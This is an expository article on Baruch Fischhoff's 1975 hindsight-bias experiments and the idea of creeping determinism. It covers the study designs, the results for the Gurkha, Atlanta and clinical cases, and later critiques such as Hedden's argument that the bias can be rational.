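# Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 hindsight experiments and the idea of creeping determinism

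## Where the experiments came from and what they set out to test

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how likely or foreseeable its outcome was. Someone who thought an election was a toss-up on Monday may well say on Wednesday that the winner was always going to win. Psychologists have found the effect in many settings. In their review of this research, Roese and Vohs (2012) stress the bias's consequences for negligence, product liability and medical malpractice cases, where a court has to decide what a defendant could have known before the harm occurred.

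Experimental study of the bias began with two 1975 papers, both based on research that Baruch Fischhoff did as a graduate student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He wrote *Hindsight ≠ foresight* alone. It appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, and a medical journal reprinted it as a classic paper in 2003. He wrote the other, *I Knew It Would Happen*, with Ruth Beyth, also of the Hebrew University, and it first came out as a technical report (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974). For the solo paper, Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a colonial war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with or without an ending. For the joint paper, he and Beyth had students forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR, and later asked them to recall their forecasts. Both studies tested whether knowing how something ended changes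 how likely it seems to have been, and whether people notice the change.

### Foresight, hindsight and two kinds of determinism

A person has outcome knowledge when they have been told, or believe they know, how an event turned out. The belief need not be true, so an experimenter can create outcome knowledge with a true or false report. A foresight judgment is a probability judgment made without outcome knowledge, and a hindsight judgment is one made with it.

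These definitions do not depend on when an event happened. A student in the 1970s who reads about a campaign of 1814 without knowing who won it is judging in foresight. In *Hindsight*, an informal account of the research written that November, Fischhoff (1974) described such a student as being in much the same position as someone watching the war at the time. He had some evidence for treating past and future alike. In five other experiments, changing when possible outcomes were set made no difference to how likely people thought they were.

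Fischhoff used "creeping determinism" to name the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. He distinguished it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen, and argued that a person can hold either without the other. His example was Carl Cletus Bowles, a convicted murderer and until then a model prisoner, who escaped in the spring of 1974 after the Oregon State Penitentiary let him out on an overnight pass. A philosophical determinist can believe that Bowles was bound to escape, yet be astonished by the news and deny that anyone could have seen it coming. A creeping determinist may never have heard of the debate over free will, but after the escape sees it as the sort of thing that was going to happen. The local newspaper reasoned this way when it blamed the warden for bad screening, on the grounds that Bowles's record,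 "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted.

The word "relatively" matters in that definition because Fischhoff and Beyth described creeping determinism as a leaning toward determinism, weaker than the theories of historical inevitability that philosophers and historians had argued over. A person who raises their estimate of an outcome's probability from 30% to 45% after learning that it happened has shown the effect, even though 45% is far from certain.

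The term "hindsight bias" came later and is broader than "creeping determinism". In *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) adapt a scheme from Roese and Vohs that divides the bias into misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), an impression of inevitability ("It had to happen"), and an impression of having foreseen the event ("I knew it would happen"). Creeping determinism is the impression of inevitability, which Fischhoff suspected produced the other two.

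### Historians, Pearl Harbor and the case conference

Historians had complained about this for decades. Fischhoff quoted Georges Florovsky, who thought that looking back makes events seem to unfold in a regular line with an inner necessity, until one feels that they could not have gone otherwise. R. H. Tawney accused his fellow historians of making an existing order look inevitable by playing up the forces that won and pushing the defeated ones out of sight. Florovsky was writing about how likely an outcome seems, and Tawney about which facts seem important. Fischhoff went on to measure both by asking students for probabilities and for ratings of how much each fact in a story had mattered.

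Fischhoff took his highest-stakes case from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the American failure to anticipate the Japanese attack of December 1941. Wohlstetter found that warnings that look unmistakable in retrospect had been mixed in with a mass of other information. Before the event, she wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Admiral Kimmel, the Navy's commander at Pearl Harbor, lost his command and dropped in rank, and in 1946 a 39-volume congressional inquiry harshly criticized the people responsible for protecting the base. Fischhoff argued that the right response depends on whether Kimmel could have foreseen the attack. If he did foresee it, or could have, he was negligent or worse, and the lesson is to find better officers. If the danger became visible only afterwards, replacing him fixes nothing, and the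 money should go into reducing surprises or preparing for them.

Some hints also came from psychology. Critics of psychiatric labelling had described how people reinterpret the life story of someone diagnosed as deviant until the diagnosis looks like its natural outcome. Research on accidents suggested that people search the details for a pattern that would make the accident seem predictable and avoidable. Fischhoff thought all this evidence was too weak to settle anything because it was indirect, imprecise, anecdotal, or mixed up with motives and emotions. Someone who reads about an accident, for example, may want it to have been avoidable. Dull, distant events are rather good test material because a student in Jerusalem has no such stake in who won a border war in Nepal.

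Fischhoff later also credited Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist. In *Hindsight bias*, a short introduction to one part of his 2011 collection *Judgment and Decision Making*, he wrote that Meehl's essay "Why I do not attend case conferences" had inspired his dissertation and that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced it. A case conference is a meeting at which clinicians discuss a patient. In a 2007 history of the research, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, Fischhoff wrote that one thing that annoyed Meehl about these meetings was the clinicians' "exaggerated feeling of having known all along" how their cases would turn out.

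### What the dates allow

Fischhoff and Beyth began their study of President Nixon's travels before the publication of the Meehl essay that is usually said to have inspired it. Bernstein and colleagues say that Fischhoff and his fellow students read Meehl, that Fischhoff at once saw a parallel in politics, and that he and Beyth then tested it on Nixon's trips. But Fischhoff and Beyth collected their first forecasts on 20 February 1972, on the eve of the China trip, and by 5 March they were asking one class to recall what it had predicted. Meehl's essay came out in 1973, so the printed version cannot have prompted the study. A draft might have reached Jerusalem earlier, but that is a guess.

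Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* says Fischhoff came across Meehl's essay by chance in a seminar "a few years" after its publication. That fits even less well, since he submitted his dissertation in May 1974. That date does leave about a year in which Meehl could have influenced the dissertation, as Fischhoff claimed in 2011. Wohlstetter's role is easier to document, because her book is in the reference lists of both 1974 reports and the 1975 solo paper, while Meehl's essay is in none of them.

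The order of the experiments is unclear because the solo paper gives no dates for its sessions. Fischhoff and Beyth introduced their Nixon hypothesis as an extrapolation from the experiments with short stories, and the solo paper refers to the Nixon research as "a fourth study". Either the story experiments were already under way in February 1972, or the papers follow the order of the argument rather than the order of the research.

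Fischhoff was born in Detroit in 1946 and took a first degree in mathematics and psychology. According to his curriculum vitae, Fischhoff (2024), he was on two Israeli kibbutzim from 1967 to 1970, then received a master's degree from the Hebrew University in 1972 and a doctorate in 1975, with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as advisors. The two seem to have taken turns. According to Sawicki (2017), in *Baruch Fischhoff*, Kahneman supervised the master's thesis while Tversky was in the United States, and Tversky supervised the doctorate to completion after his return.

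In a published interview, Klein, Hegarty and Fischhoff (2017) place the hindsight research at the start of Tversky and Kahneman's programme on judgment. That programme studied the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to estimate probabilities, and the predictable errors that result. Fischhoff used its terms in his explanations, and Tversky and Kahneman commented on drafts.

The US Department of Defense funded the research through its Advanced Research Projects Agency. The Office of Naval Research monitored the contract, and the Oregon Research Institute in Eugene issued the reports. The contract number includes the figure 73, so the funding probably started after the first Nixon forecasts. The military's interest is understandable, because an intelligence agency that misjudges how much it already knew will also misjudge how much it has learned from a new report.

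### Two hypotheses

Fischhoff's first hypothesis was that people told that something happened will assign it a higher probability than people who were not told. The second was that people who know the outcome are largely unaware that it has changed their perceptions in this way.

Fischhoff needed the second hypothesis because the first does not, on its own, describe a mistake. Outcomes are evidence, and a sensible person learns from them. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After two red and two blue draws, the chance that the fifth ball will be blue is 50%. If the fifth ball turns out to be blue, one should then put the chance of blue on that draw above 50%, because the draw is evidence about what the urn contains. They did not say how far above. If every mixture of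 colours was equally likely at the start, the standard formula for the chance of blue is (blue balls seen + 1) / (draws + 2), which gives 3/6 before the fifth draw and 4/7, or about 57%, after it.

Unlike a draw from an urn, a unique event such as a war or a summit has no model for checking whether a person has raised its probability by the right amount. Fischhoff and Beyth said they believed that most real-life increases are easy ways of making the past less surprising, but admitted that they could not verify this for the events that interested them.

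Researchers don't need to know the true odds to test whether people are aware of how learning an outcome changed their judgment. Suppose that people who have not heard the outcome rate it at 30%, and people who have heard it rate it at 45%. Nobody can say which estimate is better, but researchers can ask the informed people what they would have answered without the news. They should say about 30% if they know how the news affected them, and will say about 45% if they have no idea. If they answer well above 30%, they are mistaken about what they would have thought, even if 45% is the wiser estimate.

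Fischhoff cared about this error because it interferes with learning. Surprise gives people a reason to revise the rules they use to interpret events. If they look back and think things went roughly as they expected, they lose that reason and keep their old rules, including the ones that failed.

### Two ways of testing them

Later researchers distinguish two basic methods, and the 1975 papers supplied an early example of each.

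The hypothetical design compares people who know the outcome with other people who do not. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate it with a piano. Someone who doesn't know how many keys a standard keyboard has might guess 50. Another person, who is told that the answer is 88 and then asked what they would have guessed without being told, might say 80. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* used this design throughout. In the first experiment, the informed students judged how probable each outcome had been. In the second, they answered as if they had not heard the ending, and in the third, they guessed the answers of other students who had not heard it.

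The memory design compares a person's original forecast with their later memory of it. Fischhoff suggested an everyday version in his 1974 account, when he advised readers to ask themselves whether they had really given the Donalds' marriage only one chance in ten of lasting. A guest who wrote that figure down at the wedding may, at the couple's tenth anniversary, sincerely remember having thought the odds were about even. The Nixon study used this design to test people's memories of their forecasts about the trips.

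Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. In the hypothetical design, the experimenter decides at random who hears which ending, so a difference between the groups must come from the report itself. Participants give no earlier answer, though, so the error shows up only in group averages. The memory design records an earlier answer from every participant and uses real forecasts of real news. But Fischhoff and Beyth could not control what Nixon did in Peking, and a student with a good memory could simply repeat the old number, whether or not hindsight had biased their judgment.

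In 2011, Fischhoff judged that his contribution had been to devise tasks that clearly distinguish the bias from the learning that can come from knowing what happened. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he described the evidence in the 1975 solo paper as "initial" and reported that later studies had found the bias in many kinds of experimental and real-world settings. He wrote that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might.

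## Experiment 1: being told an outcome made it look more likely

The first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* tested whether being told an outcome makes it seem more likely. Fischhoff randomly distributed five versions of a questionnaire. Each version described the same event in about 150 words and listed the same four possible outcomes. The Before group received only this information. The four After groups were also told, in a sentence added to the end of the description, which outcome had happened. Each After group was given a different outcome, and only one could be true, so three of the four groups read a false report.

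Participants first estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", making the probabilities add up to 100%. The next page listed the facts in the description one by one. Participants then made relevance judgments by rating, from 1 to 7, how much each fact had mattered in determining the outcome.

Fischhoff used four events. One was the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which he took from E. L. Woodward's history *The Age of Reform*. Another was a near-riot in Atlanta in July 1967, from the Kerner Commission's report on civil disorders. The other two were clinical cases, "Mrs Dewar" and "George", that Albert Ellis had published. He wanted events that students could reason about but whose real outcomes they would not know, since anyone who knew the real outcome would recognize a false one.

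Fischhoff ran the Nepal and Atlanta questionnaires twice each and the two clinical cases, Mrs Dewar and George, once each, which makes six subexperiments and 547 questionnaires. Apparently only 367 people took part, because one class of 80 at the University of the Negev judged both Nepal and Mrs Dewar, and one class of 100 at the Hebrew University judged both Atlanta and George. These totals are approximate, since the printed group sizes add up to 82 for Mrs Dewar and 90 for George instead of 80 and 100.

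### The British and the Gurkhas

The Nepal description included details that could easily explain a victory by either side. The Gurkhas had been raiding Bengal, and Hastings, the governor-general of India, decided to deal with them "once and for all". The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them. The older British commanders were used to the plains, where enemies ran from a determined attack, and in the mountains they had trouble even finding the enemy. Their troops suffered from heat and cold. The British had a series of minor defeats, though one general, Ochterlony, avoided them.

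English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 to a group, gave these mean probabilities, in per cent:

| Group | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| After "British victory" | **57.2** | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| After "Gurkha victory" | 30.3 | **38.4** | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| After "stalemate, no settlement" | 25.7 | 17.0 | **48.0** | 9.9 |
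| After "stalemate with settlement" | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | **27.0** |

Every figure in bold is higher than the Before figure at the top of its column. The estimated probability of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%, of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%, of a stalemate without a settlement from 32.3% to 48.0%, and of a stalemate with a settlement from 12.3% to 27.0%. The Before group's four figures have to add up to about 100%, while the four in bold, each from a group that had read a different ending, add up to 170.6%.

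The six subexperiments allow 24 comparisons of this kind, and the After group's mean was higher in all of them. Individually, 22 of the differences were statistically significant. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Slightly over 70% of After participants gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the Before group's average.

The 23.4-point rise for British victory is the largest of the 24 effects, so it overstates the typical effect. Fischhoff printed the means for only four of the six subexperiments, saying that the two Nepal runs gave similar patterns, as did the two Atlanta runs. The runs in each pair did agree in direction, but the 16 rises he printed average 13.5 points, so the 8 he left out must average only about 5.

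### What doubled

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds of British victory were 33.8/66.2, or 0.51, in the Before group and 57.2/42.8, or 1.34, in the After group. The After odds were therefore about 2.6 times the Before odds. Fischhoff calculated this ratio for all 24 reported outcomes to measure how much being told an outcome changed people's estimates of its probability. The ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, with a mean of 1.96.

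The 1975 paper describes this as an approximate doubling of "perceived likelihood". In his informal 1974 account, Fischhoff wrote more exactly that the perceived odds had roughly doubled. The difference matters unless the probability is low. Doubling a probability of 44% gives 88%, while doubling its odds gives only 61%.

The ratio tended to be larger for outcomes that the Before group had thought unlikely, and Fischhoff concluded that the more unlikely the report, the greater its impact. Some of that correlation results from how the ratio is calculated. The Before odds are the denominator, so a Before group that happens to give an outcome a low estimate will produce both low starting odds and a high ratio. The printed results show no such trend in percentage points. The outcome rated least likely, one of the endings to George's therapy, rose by just 6 points, from 6.3% to 12.3%.

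Only 2.1% of After participants gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%, and nobody in a Before group gave any outcome 100%. The low figure is reassuring because the wording of the question allowed After participants to answer 100% correctly if they took it literally, since "the passage" included the sentence announcing the outcome. If all of the 2.1% read it that way, they raised the average by about 1.5 percentage points, which leaves most of the 10.8-point difference unexplained. Some others may have compromised between the literal reading and the intended one, and the published results cannot rule that out.

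### Which facts seemed to matter

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Fischhoff's example was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In the Hebrew-speaking class that judged the Nepal case, the Before group gave this fact a mean relevance of 4.28. The mean was 5.78 in the group told the British had won and 4.11 in the group told the Gurkhas had won. The fact seemed more relevant after a British victory because the officers' lesson then looks like a turning point, whereas it hardly matters if they lost.

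Other facts in the same class fit this pattern less well. The Before group rated the small size of the Gurkha force the most relevant fact, at 6.00. People told that the British had won rated it only 4.44, though it would seem to help explain a British victory. They also rated Ochterlony's success lower than the Before group did, at 4.11 rather than 5.56, though he was the one British commander who had been doing well. With about 16 people in each group, some of these differences are probably noise.

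Fischhoff used an analysis of variance, a method for separating the sources of variation in a set of scores, and found in every subexperiment that the pattern of ratings across the facts depended on the reported outcome. The outcome changed which facts seemed most relevant, rather than making them all seem more relevant. Because the groups differed in size, he ran the analysis three times, once after duplicating randomly chosen answers in the smaller groups, once after deleting answers from the larger ones, and once after a mixture of both. Duplicating answers makes a sample look bigger than it is, but the results also held when he only deleted answers.

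In two subexperiments, Fischhoff asked participants how much they had relied on the passage and how much on general knowledge. The Before groups reported relying more on the passage. Perhaps knowing the ending helps people think of things they already know that would explain it. But some of the outside reasons could fit different endings. In the 1974 account, Fischhoff mentioned that students brought up Vietnam and the then-current situation in the Middle East whichever ending they had read.

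### Learning from the ending

These results don't show that the After groups made a mistake, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Fischhoff asked who could disprove a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. Since no such war happened, the only estimate that can be ruled out is 100%.

He also described a case in which raising the probability is plainly right. Someone who has already seen four wars indistinguishable from this one, two of which the Gurkhas won, may properly put the probability of a Gurkha victory above 50% after hearing that they won again. The news may also justify new relevance judgments, for instance by showing how much the British suffered from the climate.

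The numbers match those in Fischhoff and Beyth's urn example, so under the same assumptions the probability should rise from 50% to about 57%, which multiplies the odds by 1.33. The experiment's average was much higher, at 1.96, but that doesn't necessarily mean the students overreacted, because the right increase depends on how much a person has already seen. Someone who has seen no draws from the urn should go from 1/2 to 2/3 on the first blue ball, which doubles the odds. Most students in Jerusalem had presumably never thought about a war in Nepal before, so their situation may have been closer to that of someone who had seen no draws.

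Philosophers have since defended the shift too. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that it is often perfectly rational. Let S be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the evidence available beforehand supported some hypothesis H. On one of his two definitions, a person shows hindsight bias if their estimate of S is higher given that H is true: E(S | H) > E(S). He gives two reasons why a sensible person's estimates would often satisfy this inequality.

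One reason an outcome can look more likely once it is known is that it hints at evidence one has not seen. A long-time railway employee knows things about a dangerous stretch of track that a briefing document cannot convey, and a derailment suggests that some of those things pointed to danger. This has little bearing on Experiment 1, because Fischhoff asked about the information in the passage, and participants had all of it.

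Hedden's other reason does apply to them. People can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten which of two ways to write one step of the formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should strongly favour the first version, although the original data have not changed.

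The students were in a milder form of the same position, and we can work out how unsure they would have to be for their answers to be reasonable. Suppose a student assumes that outcomes the evidence supports to degree S happen with that frequency. The justified rise is then the variance of S divided by its mean. In the experiment, the average rise was 10.8 points from an average starting point of 25%. That rise is justified if a student thinks two readings of the passage are equally likely, one giving the outcome a 9% chance and the other 41%. For British victory, the two readings would have to be as far apart as 6% and 62%. The first pair seems quite reasonable for someone who knows nothing about Himalayan warfare, while the second is less plausible but not absurd.

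Hedden doubts the obvious objection that a perfectly rational person would know exactly how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion, and so would learn nothing about that support from the outcome. Even a flawless reasoner should be less than certain of her own proofs if she hears that someone has probably drugged her coffee with a substance that causes unnoticeable logical slips. He adds that if the students' only fault is not knowing for certain what their evidence supports, hindsight bias is much less embarrassing than psychologists have made it sound. His defence is partial, since people may still shift their estimates too far, or shift them because it flatters them.

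*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) replies that psychologists often already recognise Hedden's principles and design their studies around them, and that ample evidence of bias remains. The first point is true of Fischhoff and Beyth, who published their urn example 45 years before Hedden's article, but it doesn't defend Experiment 1, which had no control for reasonable learning. Fischhoff conceded there that the changes "could conceivably reflect what judges learn from outcome reports". He doubted this because historians and others had complained about hindsight, but that was the same kind of anecdotal evidence he had set out to improve on.

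### Whose opinion is in question

Much of the disagreement is about what a person who knows the outcome is estimating. Kelman, Fallas and Folger (1998), in *Decomposing Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three biases that earlier accounts had treated as one. Primary bias is giving a higher prior probability to outcomes that occurred. Secondary bias is believing that one would have given that same probability before learning the outcome. Tertiary bias is believing that other people, who did not know the outcome, were unreasonable if they judged differently. Experiment 1 measured only primary bias, which is the easiest of the three to defend.

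Courts often have to judge what other people should have known. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants and found that people judged harm to have been more probable after a harmful outcome than after a neutral one. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, had argued that some adjustment of this kind is rational in law. If a defendant was in a position to know the risk but is now unwilling to say so, the accident itself is a hint about what the defendant knew.

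Sanchirico thought it plainly irrational to use the outcome when working out what one would have thought without knowing it. His footnote on Fischhoff's "seminal experiment" cites the Gurkha study for this error, but he mixes up two experiments. He describes the After groups as saying what they would have thought if they had not known the ending, which was the instruction in Experiment 2.

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post that generalises Hedden's argument, challenges even Sanchirico's plain case by applying the argument to a person's own earlier opinion. People may be unsure how confident they were that an event would happen. If they trust their own judgment, they should expect to have been more confident if the event happened than if it didn't, so they should raise their estimate of that confidence once they learn that the event happened. The shift is not justified for people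 who know exactly what probability they gave, as with a fair coin, or who have no reason to trust their judgment. The argument also doesn't settle whether people shift by the right amount.

Fischhoff has moved away from defining hindsight bias as a rise in an outcome's judged probability. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, he wrote that the bias arises when people do not realise how extensively observing an event has changed their view of the world. By that definition, Experiment 1 shows that being told an outcome changes people's judgements, but only the later experiments can show hindsight bias.

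### Did the false endings settle it?

The learning objection applies even to the 18 of the 24 reported outcomes that never happened, because whether a change of mind is reasonable depends on what a person has reason to believe. The cover sheet referred to the outcome "which actually happened", and Fischhoff had picked obscure events so that students would not recognize a false outcome. A student who trusted a false report and revised an estimate was misinformed but not necessarily irrational.

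The false endings do rule out another explanation, that the rises came from facts in the passage that really did point to what happened and that the ending merely helped people to notice. Students found support for four incompatible endings in the same dozen facts about Nepal. Truth may still have contributed a little to the rises. In the four subexperiments with printed means, the true outcomes rose by an average of 17.4 points and the false ones by 12.2, but with only four true outcomes the gap could easily be chance.

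### Probability and inevitability

An outcome with a probability of 57% is far from inevitable, and most After participants clearly thought that things could have gone otherwise. They ruled out only slightly more of the alternatives, assigning zero probability to 11.5% of the unreported outcomes, compared with 8.0% in the Before groups. The results support Fischhoff's phrase "relatively inevitable" only if it means "more likely" rather than "almost certain".

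Later researchers have directly measured how inevitable an event seems to people, along with how they misremember their own predictions and whether they feel they foresaw the event. Experiment 1 could not measure memory distortion because its participants had made no predictions beforehand, and Fischhoff did not ask them whether they would have seen the result coming.

The three components of hindsight bias can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) had 91 people listen to 16 everyday stories and imagine themselves in each. Before hearing the endings, participants rated on scales from 0 to 100 how well they knew what would happen, how far the situation was already determined, and whether it would turn out badly or well. About 10 to 15 minutes later, they heard the stories again with endings, repeated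 the first two ratings and tried to recall the third. Their memories shifted towards the actual ending by 7.2 points, which is ordinary hindsight bias, but their foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and their inevitability ratings by 8.5.

Groß and Bayen suspect that participants had trouble explaining the endings, since impressions of inevitability depend on having a causal story. Fischhoff's students had a page of facts to build one from. The studies also asked different questions. Fischhoff asked how probable one particular outcome was, while Groß and Bayen asked whether "the outcome", whatever it might be, was essentially determined. People who expect a dental appointment to go well and then hear that it went badly may decide both that a bad result had been more likely than they thought and that the outcome had been less determined than it seemed.

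## Experiments 2 and 3: trying to set the outcome aside

Experiment 1 did not show whether students knew that the endings had changed their estimates. To find out, Fischhoff gave the same four stories, each with an ending, to 80 students in an introductory statistics class at the University of the Negev. He asked the same questions, but began each set with an instruction to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". Fischhoff called these students the After (ignore) groups.

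The After (ignore) groups' answers were much closer to those of the After groups in Experiment 1 than to those of the Before groups. If the students had been able to set the outcome aside, they would have answered like the Before groups. Their mean probability for the reported outcome was higher than the Before mean in 13 of 16 cases, and the average rise was 9.2 percentage points, not significantly different from the 10.8 points in Experiment 1. Fischhoff also compared each group's full set of four probabilities. In 14 of 16 cases, the set was closer to that of the matching After group than to that of the Before group. The median difference between corresponding probabilities was 3.7 points in the comparison with the After groups and 6.4 in the comparison with the Before groups.

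### The Gurkha story hardly worked

In Experiment 2, the Gurkha war produced almost no effect, although it is the example that writers on this research tend to retell. Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% in the Before group. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 21.7%, below the Before group's 23.5%, and gave the British a 38.0% chance, more than any other group did. The estimate for a stalemate without a settlement was also lower among students who read that it had happened, at 31.9% compared with 34.7% in the Before group. Only the estimate for a stalemate with a settlement was clearly higher, at 21.2% compared with 12.4%.

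Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for this except sampling error. Averaging the printed means for each story gives these rises, in percentage points:

| Story | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 17.7 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Atlanta | 15.3 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Mrs Dewar | 11.6 | 13.2 | 3.7 |
| George | 9.4 | 13.7 | 14.5 |

The weakest story was different each time, as one would expect from chance when nearly every group has fewer than 23 people. Language may also have mattered. The Nepal figure for Experiment 1 comes from English speakers, while the students in Experiment 2 read everything in Hebrew. Hebrew speakers also judged the Nepal story in Experiment 1, in one of the two unprinted runs, where the rises were smaller on average.

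For the two clinical cases, the instruction to ignore the ending didn't reduce the effect. The rises were larger than in Experiment 1, which didn't include that instruction.

A weakness of Experiment 2 is that Fischhoff did not include a new Before group. He reused the ones from Experiment 1, who were other students, some of them at another university, so a difference between classes could be mistaken for an effect of the endings. The printed means allow a check that doesn't use the Before groups, because Fischhoff assigned the endings at random within the class. Students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher estimate than the three groups who read a different ending in 15 of 16 cases (the exception is the Gurkha victory), and the average gap was 12.1 points. This gap should be about a third larger than Fischhoff's 9.2 points, or about 12.3, because the other three groups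 had each moved some probability to their own ending. So the result doesn't seem to depend on which class supplied the Before answers.

The students' relevance ratings also depended strongly on the ending they were supposed to ignore. In his 1974 account, Fischhoff gave the example of the British troops' suffering from heat and cold. Students who were trying to ignore a Gurkha victory thought they would have seen the importance of the climate without being told who won, but the Before group had given it relatively little importance.

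One of Fischhoff's statistics for these ratings is weaker evidence than it appears, because he tested it against too low a chance level. The After and After (ignore) means were on the same side of the Before mean for 128 of 184 ratings, or 70%, and he compared this with an expected 50%. But if the three means differed only by chance, each would be equally likely to be the middle one. The Before mean would be in the middle a third of the time, and the other two would be on the same side of it the remaining two thirds of the time, or for about 123 of the 184 ratings. The evidence that the endings affected the relevance ratings therefore has to come from the analysis of variance, which does not have this flaw.

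### Guessing what other students said

In Experiment 3, 94 students from an intermediate statistics class at the same university guessed how other students had answered. According to the instructions, these were social science students elsewhere in Israel who had read the same stories without learning the outcome. One group in the class read no ending, so this time Fischhoff had a Before group from the same class. The others each read one of the four endings, so they had to guess the answers of students who knew less than they did.

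In 14 of 16 cases, students who had read an ending guessed higher than the Before group when estimating the probability that others had given it. Fischhoff reported an average difference of 8.7 points, though his printed means give 8.3. The Gurkha story showed the effect this time, at least for the two victories. Guesses for a British victory rose from 26.4% in the Before group to 39.4% among students who had read that ending, and those for a Gurkha victory rose from 24.5% to 42.6%.

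Experiment 3 has the advantage that its question has a correct answer, because other students had judged these stories without an ending. The guesses of the group that read no ending differed from the Before answers in Experiment 1 by only 3.5 points on average. Fischhoff concluded that people guess what others think by working out what they themselves would have thought. This works well if the others are similar to the guesser and know the same things. It fails when the guesser knows the ending, because the ending has already changed the guesser's own view.

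About 87% of the students wrote down reasons for their judgments. Fischhoff could not find a workable way to analyse their content, but students who had read an ending gave more of them than students who had not.

### Second-guessing the warden

A person who criticises someone else's decision after it has gone wrong has much the same task as the students in Experiment 3. Fischhoff's example in 1974 was Warden Cupp, who was responsible for the overnight pass on which Carl Bowles escaped. The Oregon legislature had set up the passes to help convicts keep in touch with the outside world. After the escape, the governor told Cupp he would have to resign if Bowles committed violence while at large. Bowles then kidnapped, and probably murdered, an Oregon couple.

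To decide whether Cupp was careless, a critic has to estimate how likely an escape looked when the warden issued the pass. The nearest parallel in Experiment 3 is the least expected ending to George's therapy. Students who had not read an ending guessed that others had given this one a 7.8% chance, while students who read that it had happened guessed 17.8%. A critic who made an error of this size would think Cupp had ignored a risk more than twice as large as the one he could see.

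The relevance judgments suggest how a critic could misread the record. If Bowles had come back on time, his good behaviour in prison would have confirmed that he could be trusted, but after the escape it took on a different meaning. Fischhoff pointed out that the governor, in threatening Cupp, treated violence as something that might or might not happen. If the danger was still unclear after Bowles had run away, it can hardly have been obvious before.

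Fischhoff allowed that the warden, Cupp, may have had access to the information needed for a better decision, but he argued that people who know about the escape cannot rely on their impression that it was available. He also thought the natural lesson was useless, since it amounted to "don't issue passes to prisoners you can see are going to escape". A more useful lesson would be that officials cannot predict very well who will come back. The state could then deny all passes, use statistics to identify the risky prisoners, or explain the risks to the public and ask it to share the responsibility.

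The experiment's result could plausibly apply to the warden, but Fischhoff did not test this. His students estimated probabilities for strangers in whom they had no stake, and he did not ask them to blame anyone.

### Unaware, unable or unwilling

Experiment 2 shows that students failed to answer as if they had not read the ending, but it doesn't show why. In his discussion, Fischhoff gave two possible reasons. People may not notice that the ending has affected them, or they may notice and be unable to undo the effect. He could not distinguish between these because he had not asked the students whether they thought the ending had influenced them. The paper's abstract is less careful and describes the students as "largely unaware" of the effect. His 1974 account also includes a case in between, in which people know that the ending has affected them but not exactly how.

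The difference matters for reducing the bias. Telling people about the effect should help if they simply don't notice it. If they can't undo it, a warning is useless, and it would be better to keep the outcome from them or have them write down their forecasts in advance. Fischhoff later concluded that warnings have no discernible effect, which counts against simple unawareness. His conclusion fits the case in between quite well, since a person who has heard the warning still doesn't know how much to correct for it.

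A 2022 study also challenges the idea that people can't undo the effect. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler had 90 participants from psychology courses at Heidelberg University judge short scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical and it gets either stronger or weaker. The instructions explained hindsight bias to everyone at the start. For one scenario, participants first read the actual outcome and tried to answer as if they didn't know it. They gave that outcome an average probability of 58.85%, compared with 49.83% from people who had not seen it. They then read the same scenario again without the outcome and were asked not to use what they had learned about it. Their average dropped to 49.22%.

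So people who had just failed to set an outcome aside apparently managed it a few moments later. Salmen and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a request. When an experimenter displays an outcome prominently and says to ignore it, participants may still take it to be relevant. When it disappears from the page, they infer that a different answer is now wanted. The effect was still present two weeks later, when 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again without seeing the outcomes. Their judgments averaged 54.22% where they had last answered without the outcome on the page, and 63.16% where they had last answered with it in view.

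The drop doesn't necessarily show that participants recovered foresight. There were two possible outcomes and the foresight average was almost exactly 50%, so a participant who gave up and answered "fifty-fifty" would look just like one who had reconstructed an uninformed view. Scenarios in which people's uninformed estimates were around 20% or 80% would be a better test.

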